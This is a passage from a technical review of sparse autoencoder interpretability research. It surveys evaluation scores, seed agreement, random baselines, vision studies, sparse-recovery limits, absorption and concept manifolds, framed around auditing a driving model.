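Here aₙ is how strongly image n activates the latent, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between a separate image encoder's representations of images n and m. The score runs from −1 to 1. If two stop signs each activate a latent at strength 1 and a red car activates it at 0.5, and the similarities are 0.9 between the signs and 0.2 between the car and each sign, the score is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.55.

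The weakness of this score is that it measures overall similarity rather than shared meaning. A latent for red borders could score lower than a latent for snowy streets because it fires on signs in snow, at night and in city traffic. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports a score of 0.492 for vision and 0.869 for language at layer 15 of the same model, and suggests that single-concept latents are inherently harder to learn for vision. That may be right, but the gap could also arise because random pairs of image patches and random pairs of words differ in average similarity. Measuring that average for each modality would help to separate the two explanations.

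Both methods start from a latent and look for what its inputs have in common. An auditor starts from a concept, such as a stop sign, and needs to know whether some latent fires whenever that concept appears. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat concepts as sets of inputs and show that these two starting points can give different answers. In their example, three latents each fire on every tiger, but one of them also fires on cars. They say a latent (or a group of latents firing together) detects a concept if it fires on all the concept's inputs, and separates the concept if it also fires on nothing else.

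A latent can pass the description test and still miss half of the cases its description covers. Suppose stop signs appear in 1 percent of scenes, and a latent fires on half of those scenes and on nothing else. The test uses 50 scenes where the latent fires and 50 where it doesn't. All of the first 50 contain a stop sign, but only about one in 200 scenes where the latent doesn't fire contains one. Predictions based on the description "stop sign" would be more than 99 percent accurate, with about one mistake in every four tests of 100 scenes.

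In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Tian, Tian and Hu measured this kind of miss in language models. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on text similar to its activating examples. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 activating examples, asked for 10 new texts with the same property, and counted how many activated the latent. They didn't include written descriptions of the latents, because a vague description could make a good latent look insensitive.

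In an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, most latents did well. But of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, rated 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the real examples themselves. So the failures were mostly due to the latents rather than the texts.

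Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 at 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 at a million. It also fell with dictionary size in smaller SAEs of seven designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, even though that design reduces absorption, one known cause of low sensitivity.

These averages come from the easier cases. Tian and colleagues kept only latents that fired often enough in 2 million tokens to supply 15 examples and that still fired on shortened snippets. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled from the largest SAE. A latent for a rare hazard would probably have failed the first filter. If a latent doesn't fire, that is weak evidence for an auditor that the network missed what the label describes, even if the label is excellent.

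### Agreement between SAEs trained on the same network

If a network has one true list of features, two SAEs trained on its activations should both find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. Because latents have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose matched them using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder weights and the decoder directions.

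agreement = (latents with the same partner both times and a cosine of at least 0.7 in both) / (all latents)

Agreement between seeds was 42 percent for SAEs with about 33,000 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30 percent for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on the small model with different seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training raised agreement, while larger dictionaries and more latents active at once lowered it. SAEs trained with the L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs.

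Latents found by only one SAE had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore probably misses some interpretable features. If an auditor trains one SAE and finds no latent for cyclists, they can't conclude that the network doesn't represent cyclists.

Low agreement between SAEs is also weaker evidence against a sparse code than it looks. The three directions in the sign, car and wet-road example lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If a second SAE finds three directions rotated by 60 degrees from those, every latent has a cosine of 0.5 with its nearest counterpart, so agreement is zero even though both dictionaries cover the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that something like this happens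 in practice. The stable latents carried most of what mattered for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents had little effect individually, but they reflected low-dimensional regions that recurred across SAEs, and each SAE divided those regions differently.

High agreement between SAEs wouldn't prove that their latents are the network's own features either. SAEs trained with the same loss have the same biases, so two of them could both learn a latent for "sign and car together" because it lowers the penalty in that loss.

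### Artificial data with a known answer

Because Korznikov and colleagues built their artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, they could score recovery directly. Each true feature f gets the score of its best match in the dictionary:

recovery of f = largest cosine between f and any dictionary direction

When some features were far more frequent than others, TopK recovered 43 percent of them and the other three designs recovered less than 10 percent. In an easier version, every feature was active with the same probability, 0.00625, so differences in frequency could not explain why a design missed a feature. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features in this version. The other three recovered almost none, even though they explained roughly 67 percent of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs instead of for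 each input, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

An SAE can reconstruct this well with the wrong directions because it has so many to choose from. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it and so accounts for about 12 percent of the activation's squared length. An SAE that uses 20 directions can account for much more.

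The result also shows that a sparse code can exist even when three leading designs fail, since the data was constructed to have an exact one.

TopK's success raises the hope that choosing the right SAE solves the problem. Its advantage may be real, but nobody can yet check it on a trained network. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to TopK's strict limit on active latents per input, which leaves training fewer alternative solutions. They regard the advantage as an artefact of the simple setup because, on a real language model, TopK SAEs with random parts remained competitive with fully trained ones, as in other designs. But that comparison doesn't measure recovery, so it can't show that TopK loses its advantage on real activations. TopK also did best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features, where its average best cosine with 20 active latents was 0.64, compared with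 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three.

### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked how much the scores fall when part of the SAE can't learn. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and alongside them three kinds of restricted SAE:

- The decoder directions stay fixed at random values, while the encoder learns when to use them.
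- The decoder directions can move, but only to within a cosine of 0.8 of their random start, which is about 37 degrees.
- The encoder weights stay fixed at random values, while the decoder directions and the firing thresholds can learn.

Besides explained variance and interpretability, they used two practical tests. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that latent alone classifies new texts. Causal editing swaps latent values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds.

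| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored within about 0.03 of the trained SAE's 0.90 on interpretability. With a random encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

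Korznikov and colleagues say that the restricted SAEs match the trained ones, but their headline figures use the best restricted version for each measure, and no single version matches the trained SAE on every measure. SAEs with fixed directions come close on probing, but their explained variance is a third lower and their editing score is almost a quarter lower. Across the layers, models and designs that the team tested with three seeds, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Because each SAE had only three seeds, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of no difference.

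In the best-performing version, each direction can turn up to 37 degrees from its start, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Requiring each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its start lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, but even then a latent's direction can reach a cosine of 0.31 with a chosen perpendicular direction. When the directions are completely fixed, the encoder still learns which inputs turn each latent on, and that is what a latent's description is about.

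Even so, the experiment shows that some tests measure very little. On layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, one SAE with fixed random directions explained none of the variance and scored no better than guessing on probing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same design. The editing score averages two parts, changing the target fact and leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing can get close to 0.5. Without that baseline, a reader might mistake 0.53 for moderate success.

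Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs. They acknowledge that their artificial features occur independently, unlike those in real networks, and that they tested only standard designs. They suspect, but don't claim to have confirmed, that a trained encoder mostly selects from many near-random directions. They advise training the restricted versions alongside any new SAE and reading the gap on each measure separately. A claim that a network is sparsely interpretable should rest on those gaps, because a score of 0.90 is hard to interpret on its own.

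### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues randomised the network instead of the SAE. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random weights of the same average and spread. They kept the trained word embeddings in some versions and randomised them too in others. They trained TopK SAEs on each version. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every word, so that no word had a consistent representation.

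The interpretability score came from a language model, which read a latent's description and some text with words marked, then judged whether the marks matched the places where the latent fired. In the largest model, SAEs on random and trained networks got overlapping scores, while the control stayed near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar. SAEs on random networks scored lower in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish trained one-layer networks from random ones.

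Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. Alternatively, random layers may themselves make activations sparser. Toy models show that both are possible, but Heap and colleagues do not determine the cause.

The latents did differ in one respect. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activity over words:

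entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on one word or word fragment. A latent that fires only on "the" has an entropy of zero. In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer, as more abstract features would produce. In the random networks it stayed lower, because the latents mostly tracked one or a few words.

A random network is sparsely interpretable in a limited sense, because a few nameable directions can reconstruct its activations, but those directions describe the input. With images, a random copy of a traffic-sign classifier would probably have latents for red areas and bright edges, because those are already in the pixels. To claim that training produced an interpretable structure, a researcher should show that the trained network outperforms its random copy on features more complex than colour. The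 size of the gap between trained and random networks may depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

### Tests on vision models

One vision study found a large gap between learned latents and random directions. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained SAEs on every layer of DINOv2, a widely used image encoder. They wanted latents that cover a whole category, such as whales, so they used WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts that includes the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset:

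coverage = (classes that activate the latent) / (classes under the narrowest heading that contains all of them)

A latent that fires on three of the four classes in a category scores 0.75. Among 491,520 SAE latents, 479 scored above 0.99, compared with 6 among the same number of random directions and none among DINOv2's 61,440 neurons. A latent that fires on a single class automatically scores 1, but in layer 36 alone, 90 latents each fully covered a category with several classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments.

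This is good evidence that DINOv2 has some nameable directions that random ones don't reproduce. It is weak evidence about the network as a whole, since 479 latents are about a tenth of one percent of the dictionary. Some of the others may match concepts that WordNet lacks. Olson and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the latents. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, these were slightly more accurate than classifiers trained on DINOv2's own activations (83.8 percent against 83.2), but on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions they were less accurate (66.3 percent against 75.2). An SAE that keeps the information needed to classify familiar images can apparently still lose some of what is needed for unfamiliar ones.

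Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reached a more pessimistic result. They trained three kinds of SAE on three image encoders and three datasets, 27 combinations in all. To score interpretability, they adapted the description test to images:

1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a model caption each square.
2. Give a language model the captions from five images that strongly activate a latent, along with the activation for each square, and ask what the latent responds to.
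3. Give it captions from ten new images, five of them random, and ask it to predict the activation for each square.
4. Take the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The SAEs explained between 89 and 99 percent of the variance, but the average correlation in each combination was only between 0.02 and 0.43. Monosemanticity scores ranged from 0.0004 to 0.106. These two measures did not correlate strongly with each other or with any of the standard scores. Under the linear representation hypothesis, as Chiaburu and colleagues formulate it, one would also expect sparse activity to occur together with low coherence (the largest absolute cosine between two dictionary directions), but in their results the sparser SAEs had higher coherence.

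The pessimistic conclusion partly reflects the particular SAEs tested. The ReLU versions kept about half of their latents active and the TopK versions about a fifth, so neither was usefully sparse. Only the third kind, which picks latents one at a time by matching pursuit, was sparse, with 0.8 percent active. It also had mostly the highest description scores, between 0.28 and 0.43. The link between sparsity and coherence comes largely from a difference between the ReLU versions and the other two, so it is weak evidence about how sparsity relates to coherence within a single design.

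The ReLU SAEs had the same coherence, 0.2111, for all six combinations of two encoders and three datasets. This would be an unlikely coincidence if training had moved the directions much, which suggests that they stayed close to a shared random start. If so, training these SAEs accidentally repeated Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, because they explained at least 93 percent of the variance with nearly random directions.

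The monosemanticity scores may also be low because these SAEs encode individual patches, so a latent that detects one small detail can fire on images that otherwise look nothing alike. In the study that introduced the score, SAEs trained on whole-image activations scored roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

Chiaburu and colleagues checked their description test against people. Its scores for individual images correlated with those of human participants at 0.62, but with only two latents and 14 images, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Shuffling the captions reduced the average score from 0.35 to about zero, so the test picks up something real. But a latent can still score badly because the captions are faulty, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, a latent for the thin red border of a distant sign would get a low score if no caption mentioned the border.

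## When features are too many or too alike to separate

When an SAE gives a poor result, an auditor needs to know whether the network's features are packed too tightly for any method to separate, in which case better tools won't help. Research on sparse codes shows how many features can be active at once before separation fails.

### How many active features a dictionary can support

An analyst who already has the correct dictionary only needs to find the strengths. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its strengths are nonzero. If two different k-sparse codes gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave nonzero strengths on at most 2k directions, and those directions would cancel exactly. A k-sparse code is therefore unique if no set of 2k or fewer directions can cancel.

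Checking every such set would take far too long, so the classical result, which David Donoho and Michael Elad published in 2003, uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different directions. A k-sparse code is unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

This is because, in a weighted sum of 2k directions, each of the other 2k − 1 directions can cancel at most a fraction μ of the one with the largest weight. If (2k − 1)μ is less than 1, which is the same condition, they can't cancel it completely. Below this limit, the analyst can also find the code efficiently by choosing the one with the smallest sum of absolute strengths among all codes that rebuild the activation.

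Coherence can't be arbitrarily small. For m directions in d dimensions, the Welch bound sets a minimum:

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

The artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues had 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, so μ is at least √(3,100 / 319,900), or 0.098. Even the best possible arrangement of directions therefore guarantees recovery for at most five active features. If the directions are random, the closest pair typically has a cosine of about 0.5, which reduces the guarantee to one active feature.

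These limits are low because they cover the worst possible combination of features. With 20 features active at strength 1 and typical cosines of 0.1, the other 19 could shift a feature's reading by 1.9 if all the overlaps had the same sign. For random directions the signs vary, so the overlaps partly cancel and typically shift the reading by about 0.44.

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies this typical case. It shows that recovery needs the number of dimensions to grow roughly as k log(m/k). Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this on artificial data with up to 200 features and found that recovery with the correct dictionary began to succeed at about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions. If their rule extends to 3,200 features, the limits for 100 dimensions are:

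| Condition | Most features active at once |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed recovery, random directions | 1 |
| Guaranteed recovery, best possible arrangement | 5 |
| Efficient recovery of most codes, random directions | about 8 |
| A unique code exists, random directions | 50 |

The last figure follows because any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certainly independent, so it takes at least 101 to cancel. With 20 active features, the sparse code is unique, but an analyst might have to search about 5 × 10⁵¹ sets of 20 directions to find it. Noise makes this harder, because directions that nearly cancel become hard to tell apart. The recovery test by Korznikov and colleagues was therefore hard even for an ideal method. But TopK succeeded when all features were equally common, which shows that an SAE could at least learn the directions.

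For a layer of 768 numbers and 49,152 directions, the same rule gives a limit of about 56 active features. The image SAEs described earlier use 64, 128 or 256 active features, so at the higher settings there is little reason to expect only one good code.

The number of dimensions needed to recover features also depends on the readout method. For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that an iterative method needs about 920 dimensions and a purely linear readout about 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096, so it could hold features that only the iterative method can recover, even if that method needs twice as many dimensions as estimated.

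All of this assumes that the directions are roughly random, but nothing in training makes them so. The sign, car and wet-road directions have a coherence of ½, so the guarantee holds only when one feature is active. A sign and a car together can still be recovered, but only because strengths can't be negative. If they could be, a wet road at strength −1 would give the same activation.

### Codes that a single pass cannot find

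Even when a unique code exists, an SAE may be unable to compute it, because its encoder has only one pass. In the 120-degree example, the "sign" latent needs encoder weights u that meet three conditions:

- u·w₁ = 1, so that a sign reads at its own strength.
- u·w₂ = 0, so that adding a car doesn't change the reading.
- u·w₃ = 0, so that adding a wet road doesn't change it either.

But w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0, so the three products must add up to 0, not 1. A bias can't fix this, because it shifts the reading by the same amount however strong the sign is.

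In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and Klindt (2024) proved a general version of this result. When features outnumber dimensions and two or more can be active, a standard SAE can't recover every sparse code, even where recovery is possible according to compressed sensing theory. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap because an SAE learns one fixed encoder for all inputs instead of solving for each input's code separately.

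The size of the gap doesn't follow from the theorem, so O'Neill and Klindt measured it on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They paired each learned latent with a true feature and averaged the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. When they supplied the correct dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10 percent higher than the standard one, and optimising the strengths separately for each input scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary from about 1,000 training examples, sparse coding beat the SAE by over 10 percent.

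On GPT-2 Small, a standard SAE left 6.2 percent of the variance unexplained, while an SAE with the stronger encoder left 5.1 percent. Both used about 40 active latents. Automated descriptions worked about equally well for 200 latents from each. This similarity only partly answers Bricken and colleagues' worry about stronger encoders, because a latent can be easy to describe even if the network doesn't use it.

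Barin-Pacela, Klindt and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the dictionary. They tested whether SAEs could handle new combinations of familiar features. This matters for driving because a model may have seen cyclists and tunnels but never a cyclist in a tunnel. In their training data, one chosen feature never appeared with any feature from half of the list, and in the test data it appeared only with features from that half.

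FISTA, a solver that repeatedly adjusts all the feature strengths together, was given the correct dictionary and tested on the new combinations. Its recovery score was at least 0.83 at every size up to 10,000 features, so the activations still contained the information needed to recover the features. With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, classical dictionary learning built around FISTA scored about 0.98 on familiar combinations after 1,000 training examples. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 examples.

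To find the cause, the team kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. For most designs, the scores stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, because a better encoder couldn't make up for wrong dictionary directions.

The headline conclusion leaves out an exception. TopK learned the best dictionary, but its encoder was a serious problem too. With 100 features, TopK's directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA used them to score about 0.87 on the new combinations. But only 49 percent of the latents that TopK's own encoder activated were correct.

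With 5,000 features or more, neither SAEs nor classical dictionary learning found the right directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning dictionaries at scale is the main open problem. But these experiments used only 5,000 training examples, so with 10,000 features and 10 active per example, each feature appeared in about five examples, which is very little data for learning a direction. SAEs for real networks train on millions or billions of activations.

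Iterative methods have a small advantage on a real language model. On eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using codes from dictionary learning averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 94.6 percent for TopK codes and 95.6 percent for the raw activations. These tasks don't include new combinations, so they don't test for the failure seen on the artificial data.

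### Shrinking and vanishing

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* examines what happens to the strengths when features overlap. It derives a formula for the best SAE when features share dimensions as opposite pairs or regular polygons. In that solution, the encoder and decoder both use the true feature directions, so the recovered strengths are

z = ReLU(WᵀWx)

where x holds the true strengths and the columns of W are the directions.

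In one of the paper's examples, the first feature has a dimension to itself and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. True strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 come out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is actually the strongest, looks weaker than the first, which is actually the weakest. The paper calls this shrinking. The L1 penalty also produces shrinkage, but it isn't the cause here because the analysis leaves it out.

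In the same 120-degree arrangement as the sign, car and wet road, three features with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 come out as 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the three are lost.

Much of the loss in both examples happens in the activation itself, although the paper presents both as failures of SAEs. Along the shared dimension in the first example, the network stores only the difference between 1.0 and 0.8, from which no decoder can recover the two numbers. In the second, the three directions sum to zero, so the activation is the same as for a sign at 0.4, a car at 0.2 and a dry road. No decoder could therefore tell that the road is wet. The SAE's only additional error is missing the car, which a better decoder would have found at 0.2.

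The paper's exception for extremely sparse features requires that two features almost never occur together, so it is little help with an ordinary street scene, where many features occur at once.

The paper's formula for the best SAE also holds less generally than the paper states. Without a sparsity penalty, a ReLU SAE with four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, rebuilds every activation in a plane exactly. The feature directions in the 120-degree example rebuild the sign-and-car activation at only half its length, so they can't be the best solution once the SAE has a fourth latent. The examples still correctly show what an encoder would read if it used the true directions.

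To limit the damage from interference between features, the paper proposes giving less weight in the reconstruction error to dimensions that many features share. Nobody knows which dimensions those are in a real network, so the language model experiments use variance as a proxy and give more weight to dimensions that vary more. In Pythia-160M, this raised interpretability scores in all 12 layers, by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

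Weighting by variance could harm an audit. In the earlier brightness example, brightness varied 99 times as much as the presence of a pedestrian. If each had its own dimension, the paper's main setting would multiply that ratio by 99² and make the pedestrian's presence almost irrelevant to the loss.

The vision experiment favours dimensions whose most strongly activating images mostly belong to one class, rather than using variance as the criterion. However, it uses the same measure to evaluate the resulting latents. It also relies on a network trained with a special method that produces some single-meaning dimensions, because ordinary vision networks have few of them.

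### Features that occur together

Most of these results assume that features occur independently. In real data, some features usually appear together, and networks can use this. In small experiments, Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features sometimes merged into one, while features that rarely occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, so they would seldom cancel each other out.

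Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied correlations in real text. They listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia articles, then trained an autoencoder to compress that list into fewer numbers and rebuild it. Because each word is a known feature, they could see exactly how the network arranged its features. It rebuilds word i as

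ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ over the other words j + bᵢ)

where f is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it isn't. In the usual account of superposition, the middle part is noise that the ReLU has to remove. Prieto and colleagues found that it could also help. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap positively, so the presence of one is evidence for the other.

The network relied heavily on surrounding words to rebuild less common words. It rebuilt "Beatles" fairly well in ordinary passages, but hardly at all when that was the only word in the input. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages containing "Beatles". A negative bias helped prevent the network from falsely detecting "Beatles" when similar words appeared without it.

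Correlated features that share directions also need smaller weights. Their total squared weight is about the number of dimensions, compared with roughly the number of features when they are kept separate. Prieto and colleagues accordingly saw more clusters of related words when they compressed the data more tightly or used weight decay.

If a driving model stored cyclists this way, it would represent a cyclist strongly next to a cycle lane and weakly on a motorway. No SAE could correct that, because the weakness would be in the network. The experiment shows only that this can happen, since its autoencoder has one hidden layer and only compresses its input. Overlap doesn't always destroy information. A linear decoder recovered the names of the months with 98 percent explained variance, even though their directions overlapped.

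An SAE's own architecture also affects how much its directions overlap. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interaction between two latents as

effective interference = (cosine between their directions) × (share of inputs on which both fire) × (average product of their strengths when both fire)

Two latents with a cosine of 0.5 that never fire together have an effective interference of zero. Another pair with a cosine of only 0.1 has an effective interference of 0.08 if both latents fire together on 20 percent of inputs and the product of their strengths averages 4 on those inputs. Coherence would rank the first pair as the bigger problem.

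Costa and Tolooshams trained four SAE designs on Pythia-160M, each with different restrictions on the encoder. In the most restricted design, the encoder had to use the decoder's directions, scaled to length one, with no bias. The directions of latents that often fired together moved towards right angles to each other during training, although overlap across the whole dictionary increased. When the encoder could have a bias, longer or shorter weights, or its own directions, latents that fired together could keep a positive overlap.

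Separate encoder directions had the largest effect. They let the encoder ignore another latent's direction even if the two decoder directions overlap, as the earlier conditions on u require. The encoder can't do this for every pair of latents, but it can come close for the pairs that matter most. In these SAEs, positive and negative interactions together amounted to 40 to 50 percent of the size of the reconstruction.

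The network was the same in every version, so an auditor can't treat overlap between two latents as evidence that the network confuses two concepts. High coherence in an SAE's dictionary may reflect the encoder's design. Costa and Tolooshams also caution that positive interference doesn't make a reconstruction better and negative interference doesn't make it worse.

### Absorption

Absorption can occur even when the network's features are perfectly separate. Suppose a driving model represents "traffic sign" and "stop" as perpendicular unit vectors s and t. Every stop sign is a traffic sign, so a stop sign produces the activation s + t.

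As in the sign-and-car example, one combined latent has a lower L1 penalty than two separate ones. The penalty is 2 for separate latents for s and t, but about 1.41 for a single latent along (s + t)/√2 at strength √2. The "traffic sign" latent can then switch off for stop signs if its encoder uses s − t, which is 1 for other signs and 0 for stop signs. Reconstruction stays perfect, but the latent now means "traffic sign, unless it is a stop sign".

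David Chanin and colleagues identified the problem in 2024 by studying spelling. Latents that seemed to detect words beginning with a particular letter failed to fire on some of those words, and a latent for the specific word fired instead.

In the traffic-sign example, the SAE is clearly at fault. The network's activation contains s at full strength for every sign, and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) could detect it. Costa and Tolooshams cite theoretical work by William Dorrell that attributes absorption to the L1 objective itself. An auditor can check for absorption by comparing a latent with a probe for the same concept. If the probe detects the concept where the latent does not, the network probably still has the information.

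A smaller dictionary has a different problem, which Chanin and colleagues called feature hedging in 2025. When an SAE has fewer latents than the network has features, it mixes parts of correlated features into the same latent. A "cyclist" latent might then respond partly to cycle lanes, even if the network represents the two separately.

### Latents that are almost always on

Some latents fire on most inputs. These dense latents fit poorly with a method that relies on sparsity, but they may represent information the network needs all the time. A driving model, for example, needs to track the car's speed in every frame. Brightness can also produce dense latents. Because latents can't be negative, an SAE may need one for "brighter than average" and another, pointing in the opposite direction, for "darker than average". At least one of them would be active in almost every scene.

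Dense latents can also be produced entirely by the SAE rather than by the data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated data in which only 10 of 100 features were active at a time, but their ReLU SAEs still activated about 90 percent of latents.

Evidence from real language models suggests that dense latents come from the network more than from SAE training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Xiaoqing Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues removed the part of the activations that dense latents covered and trained new SAEs on the rest. The new SAEs had far fewer dense latents, which would be surprising if training produced them regardless of the data. Many of the original dense latents had recognisable roles, such as tracking a word's position in the text. An auditor should therefore try to interpret dense latents before discarding them. However, a safety-relevant quantity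 that has a value in every frame may never have a sparse description.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE never rebuilds real activations perfectly. The remainder is

e = h − ĥ

and the network can use whatever information e contains. This matters for experiments that edit latents. Researchers often add e back after an edit so that reconstruction error doesn't affect the result. If they switch off a "pedestrian" latent but e still contains part of the pedestrian, the car may brake anyway. They could then wrongly conclude that the latent had nothing to do with braking.

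The unexplained variance could come from a weak encoder, from features missing from the dictionary, or from structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture. In O'Neill and Klindt's GPT-2 comparison, a stronger encoder reduced the unexplained variance by about a sixth, which gives a rough idea of the encoder's share. But the two SAEs also learned different dictionaries, so the encoder may not account for the whole improvement.

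In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark studied the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. They predicted about half of it from the original activation with a linear map. The other half seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the first, and optimising the feature strengths for each input reduced it only very slightly. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones.

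These results make it unlikely that a larger dictionary or a better encoder would remove the whole remainder. They don't show that the network lacks a sparse code, because every SAE in the comparison could have learned poor directions. But some of the remainder may come from concepts that vary along a curve, which an SAE can approximate only by using many separate directions.

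## When a concept is a curve or a surface, not a direction

A driving model has to track which way the car is pointing. Headings wrap around at 360 degrees, so a natural way to store a heading θ is as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle of radius 1. This circle is a simple concept manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which a concept varies continuously. An SAE has to describe it with latents that each have one fixed direction.

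### A heading, one direction at a time

Suppose an SAE spaces n latents evenly around the circle and uses one at a time. If the nearest latent's strength is set to minimize the error, the error equals the sine of the angle between that latent's direction and the heading. The error is largest halfway between two latents, where it is sin(180°/n). If the SAE uses two neighbouring latents at once, three directions are enough to reconstruct every heading exactly, but the L1 penalty at a halfway heading is 1/cos(180°/n).

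| Latents around the circle | Worst error, one active | Explained variance, one active | Worst L1 penalty, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 71% | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 95% | 1.08 |
| 36 | 0.09 | 99.7% | 1.004 |

Every column improves as the SAE adds latents, so an SAE with spare latents can keep improving its scores by dividing the circle more finely. It could end up with excellent scores and 36 latents, each with an accurate label such as "heading about 40 degrees", where the network has one concept.

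An analyst could instead treat two perpendicular directions as a single unit, called a block, and let their strengths be positive or negative. The block rebuilds every heading θ exactly, with strengths cos θ and sin θ.

The choice of unit also affects experiments. Switching off the 40-degree latent when the car is heading at 40 degrees moves the activation to the centre of the circle, which represents no heading. The car's response would reveal little about how the model uses headings.

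### Evidence that networks use such shapes

The best-known examples come from language models. Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that these models represent days of the week and months on circles, and that the circles causally affect the models' outputs. He argues that this refutes the one-dimensional version of the linear representation hypothesis. It counts against the strong version, in which every concept has its own direction, but not against the weak version.

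In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B sentences that varied mainly in one respect, such as a temperature or a colour. When projected onto their principal components, the activations formed curves and surfaces. Colours, for example, lay on a bowl-shaped surface organised by hue and lightness. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for one value of a concept to the average for another, the model's word probabilities changed smoothly.

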